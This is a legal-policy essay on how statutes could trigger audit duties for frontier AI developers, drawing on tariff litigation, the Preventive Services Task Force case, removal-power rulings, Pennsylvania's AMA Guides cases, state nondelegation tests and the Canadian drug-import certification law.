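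Courts scrutinize the evidence far less when the President certifies a condition than when an agency does. Under Dalton v. Specter (1994), if a statute commits a decision to the President's discretion, courts do not review how he exercised it, which is why no judge asked whether a deficit of 4% of GDP was really "large". The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency's finding as arbitrary, for example because the agency ignored the data in front of it, but the President is not an agency under that act.

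A legislature's choice of who issues a certificate also affects how much review it will get. If the President certified that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, developers could dispute what the statute meant by "help" and very little else. If the Secretary of Commerce certified it, they could also challenge the tests. That would delay the duty, but is probably worth it for a finding that depends on test results.

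Procedure is the cheapest thing to get right, and North Dakota shows that judges may enforce it to the letter. An AI statute might require the certifier to rely on a laboratory's final report. If the agency acted on a leaked draft, a developer could have the certificate thrown out even if the final report said exactly the same. (Romanick was applying state law, and other states' courts might be more forgiving.)

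The major questions doctrine also affects how judges read a trigger. Under this doctrine, courts expect Congress to grant highly consequential powers clearly and will not find them in ambiguous statutory language. The Supreme Court relied on it in West Virginia v. EPA (2022) to limit an agency. In Learning Resources, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied it to a President's tariffs, but without a majority. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result with the ordinary tools of statutory interpretation, as the U.S. Court of International Trade noted. The doctrine survives, but how far it applies to presidential findings is unsettled.

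This is less of a concern for a new AI statute that sets out the audit duty, names the certifier and describes the condition, because Congress has then clearly authorized the audits. The risk is greater if an official imposes AI duties under an older law that Congress passed for another purpose, as Trump used an older law to impose his emergency tariffs. A court could also object to a vague condition in a new law if the certifier read it to cover far more of the industry than Congress had discussed.

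### Who can sue, and for what

Only three of the twenty-six plaintiffs in the trade court won. The judges dismissed the other twenty-three, all states, because they had not shown they would pay the surcharge themselves. Those states expected their suppliers to pass the cost on, as some had done with the 2025 tariffs, but the court considered this too speculative. Washington stayed in the case because its public university imports goods directly. The university had paid about $1 million in duties in 2025 and expected to keep buying similar goods.

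The court also limited its injunction to Washington and the two companies. It did not decide whether it could protect importers who had not sued, reasoning that the winners did not need such a broad order. All other importers therefore kept paying the tariff. The three winners had to pay as well after the Federal Circuit's stay, as the law firm Steptoe explained in *Appellate court raises more uncertainty in section 122 tariff litigation*.

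These rules on standing would make it easier to challenge a certificate that triggers an AI duty than to sue for one. A developer that must commission an audit because of the certificate can easily show an injury. Someone who fears the model and wants the agency to issue a certificate is objecting that the agency has not regulated someone else, and federal courts make that kind of injury much harder to prove. Most suits would then come from companies trying to stop the duty from starting. Congress could partly correct this by letting outsiders petition the certifier and requiring a reasoned answer by a fixed date, although a petitioner might still have trouble enforcing that right in court.

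Remedies would also differ from those in the tariff cases. The Federal Circuit let collection continue partly because the government can repay an unlawful tariff with interest. But repayment can be slow. Six months after *Learning Resources*, the government was still resisting an order to repay importers who had never sued, according to ABC News' *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026). In November, lawyers for a class of importers asked for automatic refunds. Rogelberg's *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (2026) covers the wider dispute, which involves $166 billion.

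Audits have no such refund procedure. A developer that hires auditors because of a faulty certificate would probably bear the cost, which strengthens its case for pausing the duty during an appeal. But if the court pauses the duty and the certificate turns out to be sound, models released during the pause will have missed their pre-release audit. A judge would have to weigh that loss against the developer's unrecoverable expense. A statute could help by specifying whether the duty continues during an appeal.

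### Training compute as a moving term

Many AI terms could become ambiguous after a law is passed, as "balance of payments" did. Suppose Congress passed a law next year requiring audits once a certifier finds that a developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁷ operations of "training compute", without defining the term. Most people might take it to mean the arithmetic in the main training run. Five years later, developers might use most of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, or for running older models to write training material for new ones. Chips also perform operations at different levels of numerical precision, so two developers could report the same number of operations for different amounts of work.

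Judges who followed Barnett and Kelly would ask what Congress understood the term to mean when it passed the law, and might study the tables in a committee report to find out. If developers had stopped keeping records in the form those tables used, the certifier might be unable to establish that the condition was met, however powerful the models had become. Stanceu's approach avoids that problem but gives the agency more discretion. An agency could trigger or prevent audits by choosing whether to count the computing power used to write training material.

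Section 122 contains a better example. Its subsection on trade surpluses, a separate power to loosen import restrictions, requires the President to use a particular valuation of imports "as reported by the Bureau of the Census". An AI law could be just as specific about which stages of training count, how to convert between levels of precision and whose records to use. Precise definitions become outdated, so the law would also need a way to replace the method. Under Loper Bright, Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term, and judges then check whether the agency has stayed within that authority. The agency should have to publish any new method before it tests a model, so that it cannot choose the method after seeing the result.

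A second condition would be useful in case the computing measure became obsolete. The audits could then still start if the certifier found that a model had passed a specified capability test. The certifier should also publish its result under every accepted method of counting, including those it considers outdated. Trump claimed that the deficit was large "under any of these methods" but gave no figure for the basic balance. Stanceu thought that, on the majority's own reasoning, the proclamation would have been upheld if it had included a finding of a large and serious basic balance deficit.

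## Health panels whose recommendations bind insurers

Presidents issued the certificates in the embargo and tariff cases, and a state attorney general issued the one in North Dakota. In American health insurance, the certifier is a panel of outside experts. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most health plans to cover certain preventive services without charging the patient, but Congress did not list those services. It tied the duty to the recommendations of several bodies, including the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose 16 unpaid members are mostly doctors and researchers. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* (2025) describes how the panel's work becomes a duty:

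1. The Task Force chooses a service, such as lung cancer screening, reviews the evidence, takes public comments on a draft and votes on a grade.
2. An A means high certainty of a substantial net benefit, and a B means at least moderate certainty of a moderate one. The other grades, including an I for insufficient evidence, create no duty.
3. After an A or B, an interval of at least one year begins. The Secretary of Health and Human Services decides how long it lasts.
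4. Most plans must then cover the service without a copayment or deductible.

This trigger can operate any number of times without a new vote by Congress. More than 40 services have an A or B grade, and the panel can later vote to change a grade, which gives the law a kind of revocation rule. *Kennedy v. Braidwood*, an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, reports that about 100 million privately insured people a year receive free preventive care under the Act. The Act sets a minimum lead time but no maximum, and government lawyers have argued that the Secretary can delay a recommendation indefinitely.

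A second panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), recommends vaccines. A regulation adds a step to this trigger by treating a recommendation as "in effect" only after the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts it.

### The case against the Task Force

The Task Force only gave advice from 1984 until 2010, when Congress made its grades binding. The director of a research agency inside the health department still chose the Task Force's members, which created a constitutional problem. Under the Appointments Clause, the President must nominate and the Senate must confirm "principal" officers, who exercise significant federal authority and have no superior except the President. Congress may let a department head appoint "inferior" officers, whose work a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises. The agency's director was not a department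 head and had not been confirmed by the Senate.

Four individuals and two businesses sued in Texas in 2020. The lead plaintiff, Braidwood Management, insures its staff of about 70 and objected on religious grounds to covering drugs that prevent HIV. It won an exemption, which the government did not appeal. Its claim about appointments could have affected far more people, because it threatened every duty based on a Task Force recommendation made after the Act passed.

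The government first argued that the members were not officers. According to The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision* (2025), it compared their grades to standards that private organisations write and regulations then make binding. The district judge disagreed. On appeal, the government dropped that argument and said instead that the members were inferior officers under the Secretary, who reappointed all of them in June 2023 while the appeal was pending. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, still ruled for Braidwood, reasoning that a panel the statute calls "independent" could not also answer to a politician.

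The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion relies on two powers of the Secretary. First, the Secretary can dismiss the Task Force's members, because an official who appoints someone can normally dismiss them too, and no statute protects these members. If he dislikes a new grade, he has at least a year to ask the panel to withdraw it, dismiss the members who refuse and have their replacements rescind it. Second, he can review grades directly. Kavanaugh held that the Secretary's general authority over the Public Health Service lets him declare that a grade is not "in effect", or write a regulation, like the one for vaccines, under which no grade counts until he approves it. On this reasoning, the Secretary can stop the duty during the lead time that insurers use to prepare.

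The statute also says that members "shall be independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". Kavanaugh read "independent" to mean independent of the universities, hospitals and professional associations the members come from, citing the panel's strict conflict-of-interest rules. He thought the sentence at most protects members while they write a recommendation, and that the Secretary can still block the result.

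Braidwood also argued that the Secretary could not order the panel to award an A or B. Kavanaugh answered that the Secretary sometimes could in effect, by replacing members. He added that a refusal to award a high grade is less worrying, because insurers then remain free to cover the service or not. That makes sense if the danger is an official who imposes duties without supervision, but it is much less reassuring for an AI law, where the greater danger may be that nobody certifies a dangerous model.

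### Thomas's dissent

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch, would have sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit to decide whether Congress had ever let the Secretary appoint the members. If forced to answer, he would have said no. Senate confirmation is the Constitution's default, and he thought Congress had to be explicit to depart from it. The statute requires the research agency's director to "convene" the panel. The majority read "convene" to include appointing, and concluded that a 1966 reorganisation plan, which Congress ratified in 1984, transferred the director's power to the Secretary. Thomas objected that "convene" means to call together, and that a plan from 1966 could not transfer a power Congress created in 1999.

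Thomas also thought that Congress had wanted the Task Force to answer to the President alone, presumably because experts would judge medical evidence better than the Secretary. The statute supports him, since it places a research centre "within the Agency" but calls the Task Force "independent". The majority's best reply is that Congress protected research ethics boards in the same health service from dismissal but gave the Task Force no such protection. Thomas is more convincing about what Congress wanted in 2010, but his reading would not have kept politics out of the Task Force, because the President would have chosen its members, subject to Senate confirmation, and supervised them directly.

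The plaintiffs also claimed that Congress had violated the nondelegation doctrine by giving the panel legislative power. The district judge rejected this in 2022 because the Act supplied an intelligible principle, and the Supreme Court considered only the appointments question. The claim would probably be no stronger now. Congress told the Task Force to study the effectiveness, appropriateness and cost-effectiveness of preventive services, which is more guidance than the word "sufficient" gave in *Consumers' Research*, decided the same day.

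*ACA Preventive Services Are Back at the Supreme Court* (Sobel, Salganicoff and Felix, 2025) explains that the district court found no appointments problem with ACIP because the Secretary could choose whether to ratify its recommendations. The separate question of whether he had ratified them properly went back to the district court.

### What the Secretary did next

The scheme survived because a politician, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, could control the experts. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was already doing so as Secretary by the time of the ruling. The law professor Abbe Gluck, in *Expertise after Chevron*, calls the result "potentially pyrrhic". The Biden administration had argued for the Secretary's control to save free preventive care, and Kennedy, known for his controversial views on vaccines, took over that argument.

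Earlier in June 2025, Kennedy had dismissed all 17 members of ACIP and appointed eight new ones. KFF reported that within weeks the new committee had reconsidered one type of flu vaccine and said it would re-examine the childhood vaccine schedule. A lawsuit soon challenged the removal of the COVID-19 vaccine from the recommended schedules for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. Gluck expected such challenges to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act. Kavanaugh's opinion did not address whether the Secretary needs scientific reasons to block a recommendation.

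Kennedy changed the Task Force more slowly. His department cancelled the Task Force's July 2025 meeting, and a government shutdown prevented the one in November, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health* (2026). He dismissed two of the panel's leaders in the spring of 2026 and filled half its seats in September.

On 19 and 20 November 2026, the panel met to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), by AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers, gives a mixed account. Members asked rigorous questions about benefits and harms, and the agency livestreamed much of the meeting. But some members said that health department officials had edited the panel's cervical cancer recommendation, in part by removing references to race and ethnicity. When members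 asked to reopen public comment, they were told that the changes were merely editorial, and they disagreed.

All 16 members now serve under conflict-of-interest waivers, whereas the department used to ask candidates to sell conflicting investments. The agency's director said the agency would not publish members' financial conflicts. This undermines even Kavanaugh's narrow reading of "independent", which relied on conflict-of-interest rules to keep outside interests away from the panel.

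The twenty months between meetings are a clearer warning for AI law than the evidence above, which does not prove that politics has changed a grade. Insurers' existing duties continued, but the panel could not vote on new ones without meeting, so the Secretary did not have to overrule anyone. A draft recommendation on vitamin D and calcium had been waiting since 2024 and was still not on the November agenda. An AI panel would be easier to stop in this way, since it may have only one important certificate to issue.

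### States choose other advisers

Many states had written ACIP's advice into their own laws, for example to decide which vaccines insurers must cover or pharmacists may give. When Kennedy replaced the committee's members, the new members' advice automatically applied under those laws. In September 2025 California changed its law to use ACIP's recommendations as they stood on 1 January 2025, and let the state health department update them with the help of medical societies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics. Pennsylvania's pharmacy board kept the federal advice but also let pharmacists follow the advice of several medical societies.

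California's fixed date protects the state from later changes to the committee, but the list will become outdated unless the health department keeps revising it. Pennsylvania's approach stays current, though it gives private societies some influence over what a licensed pharmacist may do. A state AI law that relies on a federal agency's tests would face the same choice if a new administration replaced the testers. The legislature could prepare for that by naming a second certifier in the original bill.

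### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress never protected the Task Force's members from dismissal. Until 2026, a drafter could have tried to avoid that mistake by creating a commission whose members the President could remove only for neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in Humphrey's Executor (1935), but overruled that decision by six votes to three in Trump v. Slaughter on 29 June 2026.

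Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner, without claiming she had done anything wrong. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove those who use it. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the Court considered all three executive. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, answered that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

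An AI commission that only tested models and reported the scores would probably still exercise executive power if its certificate forced developers to obtain audits. The commission might argue otherwise, since the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. But according to the majority, an agency exercises that power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, and in *Braidwood* both sides agreed that the Task Force's members became officers once their grades bound insurers.

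The Federal Reserve is an exception, but an AI certifier could not easily use it. In Trump v. Cook, decided the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Reserve's governors because of the Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow.

Congress could instead put the testers in the legislative branch. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Roberts's statement that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Such an office could test models and publish the results even if the President objected, but it probably could not issue the certificate. In Bowsher v. Synar (1986), the Supreme Court struck down part of a deficit law that required the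 President to order spending cuts specified in a report by the Comptroller General. Congress could remove the Comptroller General, so he could not execute the law. The statute's fallback was for Congress to vote on the cuts itself, and an AI law with that fallback would lose the main advantage of a trigger.

The Research Service suggests other ways to limit presidential influence, including quorums and supermajority votes. These would make it harder for a commission to act, which helps if the fear is that a President will use it to punish companies. But they would also make it easier to block a certificate. A President who opposed the audits could leave seats empty until the commission lacked a quorum. A better rule would require a supermajority only to withdraw a certificate.

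### Appointing and overruling an AI panel

If the invented audit law let a panel of biologists and AI researchers under the Secretary of Commerce issue the certificate, the statute should say that the Secretary "appoints" the members. Congress used "convene" for the Task Force, which contributed to five years of litigation, and three justices still dissented in *Braidwood*. Senate confirmation would satisfy both sides in that case, but it is slow, and the panel could not certify anything until its members were confirmed.

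Congress may still be able to give panel members some protection from dismissal. Administrative patent judges can be removed only for cause, and the Supreme Court accepts them as inferior officers because a Senate-confirmed director can review their decisions. An AI panel could copy that model, with fixed terms and a Secretary who can overrule the panel but cannot dismiss its members for disagreeing. *Slaughter* makes this less certain, because the Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect inferior officers. The clause should therefore be drafted to work even without the protection.

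Congress can let a department head appoint the panel only if the Secretary can overrule it, but Congress can regulate how the Secretary uses that power. The statute could give the Secretary 60 days to reject a finding in writing, with reasons based on the test evidence, and require the panel to publish its original finding on the day it votes. Under *Braidwood*, the Secretary must be able to review the panel's decisions but need not review each one, so a finding could take effect automatically if the Secretary did nothing. The Secretary then couldn't block the audits by inaction, and a written rejection would give a court something to review. But if Congress allowed rejection on only a few narrow grounds, a court might decide that the panel had no real superior.

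Congress could instead make the panel purely advisory, so that its finding has no legal effect until the Secretary adopts it. The panel's members would then probably not be officers, just as the Task Force's were not before 2010, and the questions about their appointment would mostly disappear. But the Secretary could keep the duty from starting by ignoring the finding. Congress could set a deadline for the decision, though someone with standing would have to sue if the Secretary missed it. Giving the finding automatic effect seems worth the added constitutional risk, because delay is the more likely failure.

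Neither version helps if the panel never votes. The statute should set dates for testing and let the panel's members call meetings, so that the Secretary cannot postpone a finding by cancelling a meeting. It should also fund the laboratory work separately from the department's other programmes. Even then, a Secretary who can replace the members can influence what they find. A backstop date is the only protection that does not depend on who the members are.

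### Private evaluators

Government testers may lack the staff or equipment to test a frontier model, so Congress might want to rely on a private evaluator. The Task Force's members were also outside volunteers, but they were still officers once their decisions had legal force. If a private company's report were enough to start the audits, a developer could object that the company's staff were improperly appointed officers.

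The vaccine regulation suggests a simple solution. The evaluator's finding would have no effect until a properly appointed official adopts it. That would also satisfy the rule on private parties in *Consumers' Research*. The official would need the raw results and enough technical staff to disagree with the finding, since a department that cannot check a report will in practice approve whatever it receives.

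The evaluator would still have conflicts of interest even if an official adopted its findings. Few firms can test frontier models for biological risks, and many of their possible clients are the developers that a certificate would burden. The statute should bar the evaluator from working for those developers during the contract and for some time after, and require any waiver to be published. The Task Force's conflict rules weakened when the department changed its practice, so these restrictions belong in the statute, where a Secretary cannot waive them.

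## Medical impairment guides: limits in state constitutions

The frontier AI statutes in the United States are state laws, passed by California, New York and Illinois. A developer who thinks a state legislature has delegated too much power can sue under that state's constitution, and state judges need not be as lenient as the US Supreme Court. Pennsylvania's highest court struck down one delegation in 2016 and another in 2017. According to Wecht and McIntyre's *Nondelegation in Pennsylvania* (2023), the US Supreme Court has struck down only two in its entire history. David Wecht, a Pennsylvania justice, wrote the 2017 decision, which concerned a medical impairment guide.

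### The most recent edition

Mary Ann Protz hurt her knee in 2007 while working for a Pennsylvania school district, which began paying her disability benefits. A 1996 state law let an employer send a worker for a medical rating after about two years of such benefits. The doctor had to express the worker's permanent impairment as a percentage, using "the most recent edition" of the American Medical Association's *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*. Workers rated at 50% or more kept their benefits, but those with lower ratings could receive them for at most another 500 weeks. In 2011 a doctor rated Protz at 10% under the Sixth Edition, published in 2008. The Fourth Edition was the most recent when the legislature passed the law.

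Each new edition took legal effect when the association published it, without a vote or any official's approval. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that this violated the state constitution. Under Wecht's majority opinion, a legislature may adopt an outside text that already exists, but it may not adopt later versions "sight unseen" unless it gives the outside body criteria to follow. Pennsylvania's legislature had given none. The association could have written a formula under which nearly every worker reached 50% impairment, or almost none did, and it could have published a new one every ten weeks. It did not have to hold hearings, take comments or give reasons that a court could review. Wecht added that he had no reason to think the association had abused this freedom.

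The school district argued that the legislature had made a policy decision by choosing to use the latest medical knowledge. Wecht called this circular, since a legislature could then escape the rule against delegation by deciding to delegate. Justice Baer, dissenting, found the district's argument convincing. He pointed out that licensed doctors made the ratings, and warned that many other Pennsylvania statutes relied on current outside standards.

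An impairment percentage in the *Guides* is partly a judgment about how much a bad knee matters compared with, say, a bad back. Baer would be right if it were only a measurement. The 50% threshold has no meaning apart from the formula used to calculate the percentage, so whoever rewrites the formula also changes what the threshold requires. An AI statute with a pass mark of 50% on "the latest version" of a test would have the same defect, because the test's author could make the questions harder.

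The court did not decide whether a legislature may ever delegate to a private body. It noted, however, that Pennsylvania might have been unable to guide the association even if it had tried. The First Amendment limits what a state can tell a private publisher to write, and because 44 states used the *Guides*, the association was unlikely to follow instructions from any one of them.

A lower court had tried to save the 1996 law by reading it to mean only the Fourth Edition. The Supreme Court rejected that reading because the legislature had named the Fourth Edition elsewhere in the same act and so must have meant something different here. The rest of the section made no sense without the *Guides*, so the court struck down the whole section. A drafter who wants judges to fall back on an older version should say so in the bill.

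### A fixed edition and its cost

In October 2018 the legislature passed a replacement, Act 111, which specifies the "6th edition (second printing April 2009)", the edition Protz's doctor had used, and lowers the threshold from 50% to 35%. Pennsylvania's labour federation sued, objecting that the association still held no hearings and answered to no voters. In *Pennsylvania AFL-CIO v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*, Judge Cohn Jubelirer (2019) held that this no longer mattered because the legislature had adopted an existing text as its own and so had delegated nothing. Later revisions would have no effect unless the legislature voted again. The state's Supreme Court affirmed her decision in 2020.

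The drawback of adopting a fixed edition is that it ages. The Pennsylvania Medical Society's *AMA Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment 6th edition* still directed doctors to the 2009 printing in July 2021. Sherri Connelly, who injured her wrist in 1994 and received a 5% rating in 2023, argued that a fixed edition could become obsolete. Judge McCullough rejected her challenge on 31 August 2026 in *Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service* (2026), as the same court had done with similar challenges in dozens of earlier cases. Pennsylvania can still use a seventeen-year-old medical guide, but an AI test written into law the same way might be useless after two years.

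Pennsylvania's courts upheld a building law in 2010 that relied on future editions of a standard, but in 2018 they struck down a fireworks law that adopted a private safety code "or any subsequent edition". Cohn Jubelirer explained that under the building law, a council of people from the construction industry reviewed each revision against criteria in the statute, and the state's labour department had to leave out any change the council rejected. Chief Justice Saylor, concurring in *Protz*, also suggested that continuing legislative or administrative review might have saved the 1996 law.

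The 2016 decision that Wecht and McIntyre discuss involved an actual trigger. Once Pennsylvania's Secretary of Education declared a school district "distressed", as he did with Philadelphia's in 2001, a commission replaced its school board and could suspend almost any part of the state's school code. When the commission suspended a provision to cap one charter school's enrolment, the school sued and won. The court objected to the unlimited power that the commission gained from the declaration, not to the declaration itself. An AI law with a precise trigger can therefore still be struck down if the duty it triggers is vague.

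### States that accepted later editions

New Mexico's law also required "the most recent edition" of the *Guides*, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it. In *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital*, Chief Justice Baca (1996) relied on the association's independence and expertise, the legislature's lack of time and medical knowledge, and the discretion doctors and judges kept. He also reasoned that the association wrote the *Guides* for purposes unrelated to the statute. Maine's highest court had used that argument to let the state require pharmacists to have a degree from a privately accredited school, because the accreditor would have assessed the schools anyway.

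That reasoning is harder to apply to AI, because a committee of developers that knew its next edition would trigger an audit duty would write it with the statute in mind.

In *Gutierrez v. Industrial Commission of Arizona* (2011), Arizona's high court upheld a "most recent edition" rule on the narrower ground that a recommendation delegates no power. The rule said only that doctors "should" use the *Guides* "if applicable". Even so, the new edition determined the outcome of Jesus Gutierrez's claim, because his back injury rated 5% under the Fifth Edition and nothing under the Sixth. Chief Justice Berch's opinion also cited a 1978 Arizona decision that rejected adopting future federal rules because the state legislature "exercises absolutely no control over Congress or its agencies".

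The Kansas case raised a different issue from Pennsylvania's. The Kansas law named the Sixth Edition, so legislators were not adopting text they hadn't seen. Howard Johnson, who had a 6% rating after neck surgery, argued that the edition's lower ratings denied him an adequate remedy, according to Midpage's *Johnson v. U.S. Food Service* (2021). The state's Supreme Court upheld the law by reading the reference as a "guideline" and not a "mandate", as WorkCompWriter's *Kansas Supreme Court Says Use of 6th Edition of AMA Guides is Constitutional* (2021) reported. Under that reading, appeal judges sent back a worker's rating because it seemed to rest on the Sixth Edition alone, in a later decision posted by the Kansas Courts. Treating an outside standard as advisory can save a statute, but someone then has to make the decision that the standard would otherwise have settled.

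### An event or an opinion

State judges disagreed about contingent laws long before anyone wrote the *Guides*. In 1849 New York's legislature passed an act to establish free schools and asked the voters to decide "whether this act shall or shall not become a law". The state's highest court held the act invalid in *Barto v. Himrod* (1853). The judges accepted that a law may wait for an uncertain event, but only if the event affects whether the law is a good idea and the legislators have decided for themselves that the law is worth having if the event occurs. They reasoned that a popular vote did not affect whether free schools were a good idea, and compared the vote to letting the Catholic archbishop certify whether, in his opinion, the act ought to become law.

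The legislature also had not authorised anyone to certify the statewide result of the vote on the act, though local inspectors had to count the ballots. The judges would have ruled against the act for that reason alone, since nobody had legally established that the voters approved it. By then the legislature had passed a new schools act in the ordinary way.

A Michigan alcohol law was to take effect in December 1853 if voters approved it that June, and years later if they rejected it. Although the law would take effect either way, the judges in *People v. Collins* divided evenly on whether it was valid. Everyone conceded that a legislature can make a law depend on an uncertain event.

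Pennsylvania's Supreme Court was more permissive in Locke's Appeal (1873), which concerned a law that let voters in part of Philadelphia decide whether anyone could get a licence to sell alcohol there. Justice Agnew reasoned that the law was complete when it passed and that the vote only settled a fact on which the law's operation depended. The US Supreme Court borrowed from this decision in Field v. Clark.

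The vote is hard to describe as a fact, because someone who votes against licences is expressing an opinion about them. The result is easier to defend as a decision by voters on a local matter, and New York's judges also came to allow local votes of that kind. The exception for local matters would not cover a statewide AI duty.

*Barto* is still useful for choosing a condition. A model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon affects whether audits are worth their cost, so it is the sort of event the New York judges had in mind. A finding that "AI poses unacceptable risk" is closer to the archbishop's certificate.

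### The tests in the three AI states

California's test comes from Kugler v. Yocum (1968). Firefighters in Alhambra proposed an ordinance that would pay them at least the average of what firefighters earned in the city and county of Los Angeles. Alhambra's council objected that outsiders would then set its wages. The state's Supreme Court disagreed. It asked whether the lawmakers had settled the fundamental policy and whether there were safeguards against abuse, and said it would intervene only in cases of "total abdication". The safeguard was that Los Angeles had to pay its own firefighters the wages it set, so it had no reason to make them extravagant. The court applied the same approach in Gerawan Farming (2017), upholding a law under which a mediator could set the terms of a farm union's first contract, subject to review by a state board.

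The test in New York's Boreali v. Axelrod (1987) mainly concerns how an agency has used its power. A state health council had banned smoking in many indoor places. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, accepted the council's founding statute but struck down the ban for four reasons. The council had made its own judgments in weighing health against business interests, for example by exempting bars. It had written the rules without guidance from the legislature, it had acted after legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on a ban, and it had needed little medical expertise to draft the rules. In 2014 the court used these factors to reject New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. In 2023 it applied the same test and upheld state rules on searching a DNA database for suspects' relatives.

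Illinois has the most lenient stated test. In *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), a policyholder challenged the state insurance director's power to write a standard fire policy. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the power because the legislature had identified whom the director could regulate, what harm he was to prevent and what general means he could use. The court relied on *Stofer* in 1997, in a dispute over a state panel's control of a troubled school district in East St. Louis.

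### Three ways to start a state audit duty

Suppose each state required frontier developers to commission audits and had to choose who would establish the condition that triggers this duty. The older cases suggest the following forecast, though none of them concerned AI.

| What starts the duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state agency finds that a model passed a test described in the statute | Safe | Safe | Safe |
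| A federal institute reports the same finding | Probably valid | Uncertain | Probably valid |
| A model meets the criteria in the latest version of a private standard | Risky | Very risky | Risky |

The state agency is the safest choice of certifier in every state. The legislature would already have decided who must do what and how dangerous a model must be, which should satisfy *Kugler* and *Stofer*. The statute's wording matters most in New York. If it said "unacceptable risk" instead of describing a test, the agency would have to balance safety against the industry's interests, as the health council did with smoking, and a record of failed AI bills would weaken the agency's position further.

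A federal institute, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is outside the state's control. The California court in *Kugler* did not object to Los Angeles being outside Alhambra's control, and the institute, like Los Angeles, would be acting for its own reasons. But in *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the same court read a state land law as adopting a treaty only as it stood when the law passed, partly because it doubted that future treaties could change state law. New York's highest court went further in *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), striking down a law that turned federal industry codes into state law once someone filed them with the state.

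A duty triggered by a test result is easier to defend than one that depends on an outside code, because the result establishes a fact without changing the duty the state wrote. The statute should therefore refer to a finding by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation about a particular model, not to the Center's current definition of "dangerous". Even a valid clause could fail in practice, because a state cannot make a federal office test anything. The Center was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, so the statute should also provide for a successor.

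A law that ties a duty to the latest version of a private standard repeats the mistake in *Protz*. That decision does not bind the other three states, but its reasoning fits their tests, particularly the requirement of safeguards in *Kugler*. Los Angeles had to pay the wages it set, which discouraged it from setting them too high, whereas a standards committee made up of developers would gain from a version that no model ever triggered. Illinois courts may be more lenient, because *Stofer* requires the legislature to identify the regulated people, the harm and the means. But *Stofer* involved a public official, so it offers little guidance on private bodies.

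A state that wants to use a private test can name a dated version and let its agency adopt later ones after public comment, much as Pennsylvania does with building codes. Illinois's administrative procedure law already requires agencies that adopt an outside standard by rule to state that later editions are not included. Under this approach, the agency would have to act on every new version, which is slow, and a developer could challenge each adoption. The statute should keep the old version in force until the agency has finished adopting the new one, so that a dispute does not leave the state without a test.

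## Drug imports from Canada: a law that waited twenty years for a certificate

For almost twenty years, no official would issue the certificate required under Congress's law on drug imports from Canada. Most of the disputes discussed so far were about certificates that officials had issued.

Congress passed the first version of the law in October 2000, when Canadians were paying much less than Americans for the same medicines. In *Vermont v. Leavitt* (2005), Chief Judge Sessions of the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont compared prices on Canusa Avenue, which runs along the border. A resident on the Canadian side could buy 90 days of the cholesterol drug Lipitor for $170, while a neighbour on the Vermont side had to pay about $330. The Vermont neighbour could not legally order the Canadian pills, because federal law bars nearly all such imports. Only the manufacturer may bring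 back a drug that it made in the United States and exported. A foreign version counts as unapproved if its label or production line differs from the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved, even if the pill is chemically the same.

### How to start imports, and how to stop them

Section 804 of the federal drug statute (Title 21 of the U.S. Code) directs the Secretary of Health and Human Services to write regulations allowing pharmacists and wholesalers to import drugs from Canada. It also provides waivers for individuals. But under subsection (l), none of this takes effect unless the Secretary certifies to Congress that it will "pose no additional risk to the public's health and safety" and will significantly reduce costs for American consumers. The 2000 version had nearly the same test but required the Secretary to "demonstrate" both points. Congress changed the verb to "certify"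 when it replaced the law in 2003.

Congress wrote subsection (l)'s revocation rule in far more detail than its test for starting imports. To stop imports, the Secretary must hold a formal hearing, find that the imports more likely than not increase the risk to the public, describe that risk in quantitative terms and consider ways to reduce it. The Secretary must then weigh the risk against the benefits, including medicine for people who would otherwise go without. The test for starting imports doesn't include this weighing, so read literally, even a tiny added risk would rule out the certificate, however many patients would benefit.

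### Why nobody certified

Donna Shalala, the Secretary when the first law passed, declined to certify, and so did her successor, Tommy Thompson. Both thought imported drugs might add to the risks. In December 2004 the health department explained its doubts more fully in a report that Congress had ordered. *Montgomery County, Maryland v. Mike Leavitt* (2006), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, quotes the report's conclusion that an opening in the "closed" American supply system would "likely result in some increase in risk". A Secretary could certify safety only after creating safeguards equivalent to the FDA's approval standards. The department also expected imports to save only 1 or 2% of national drug spending.

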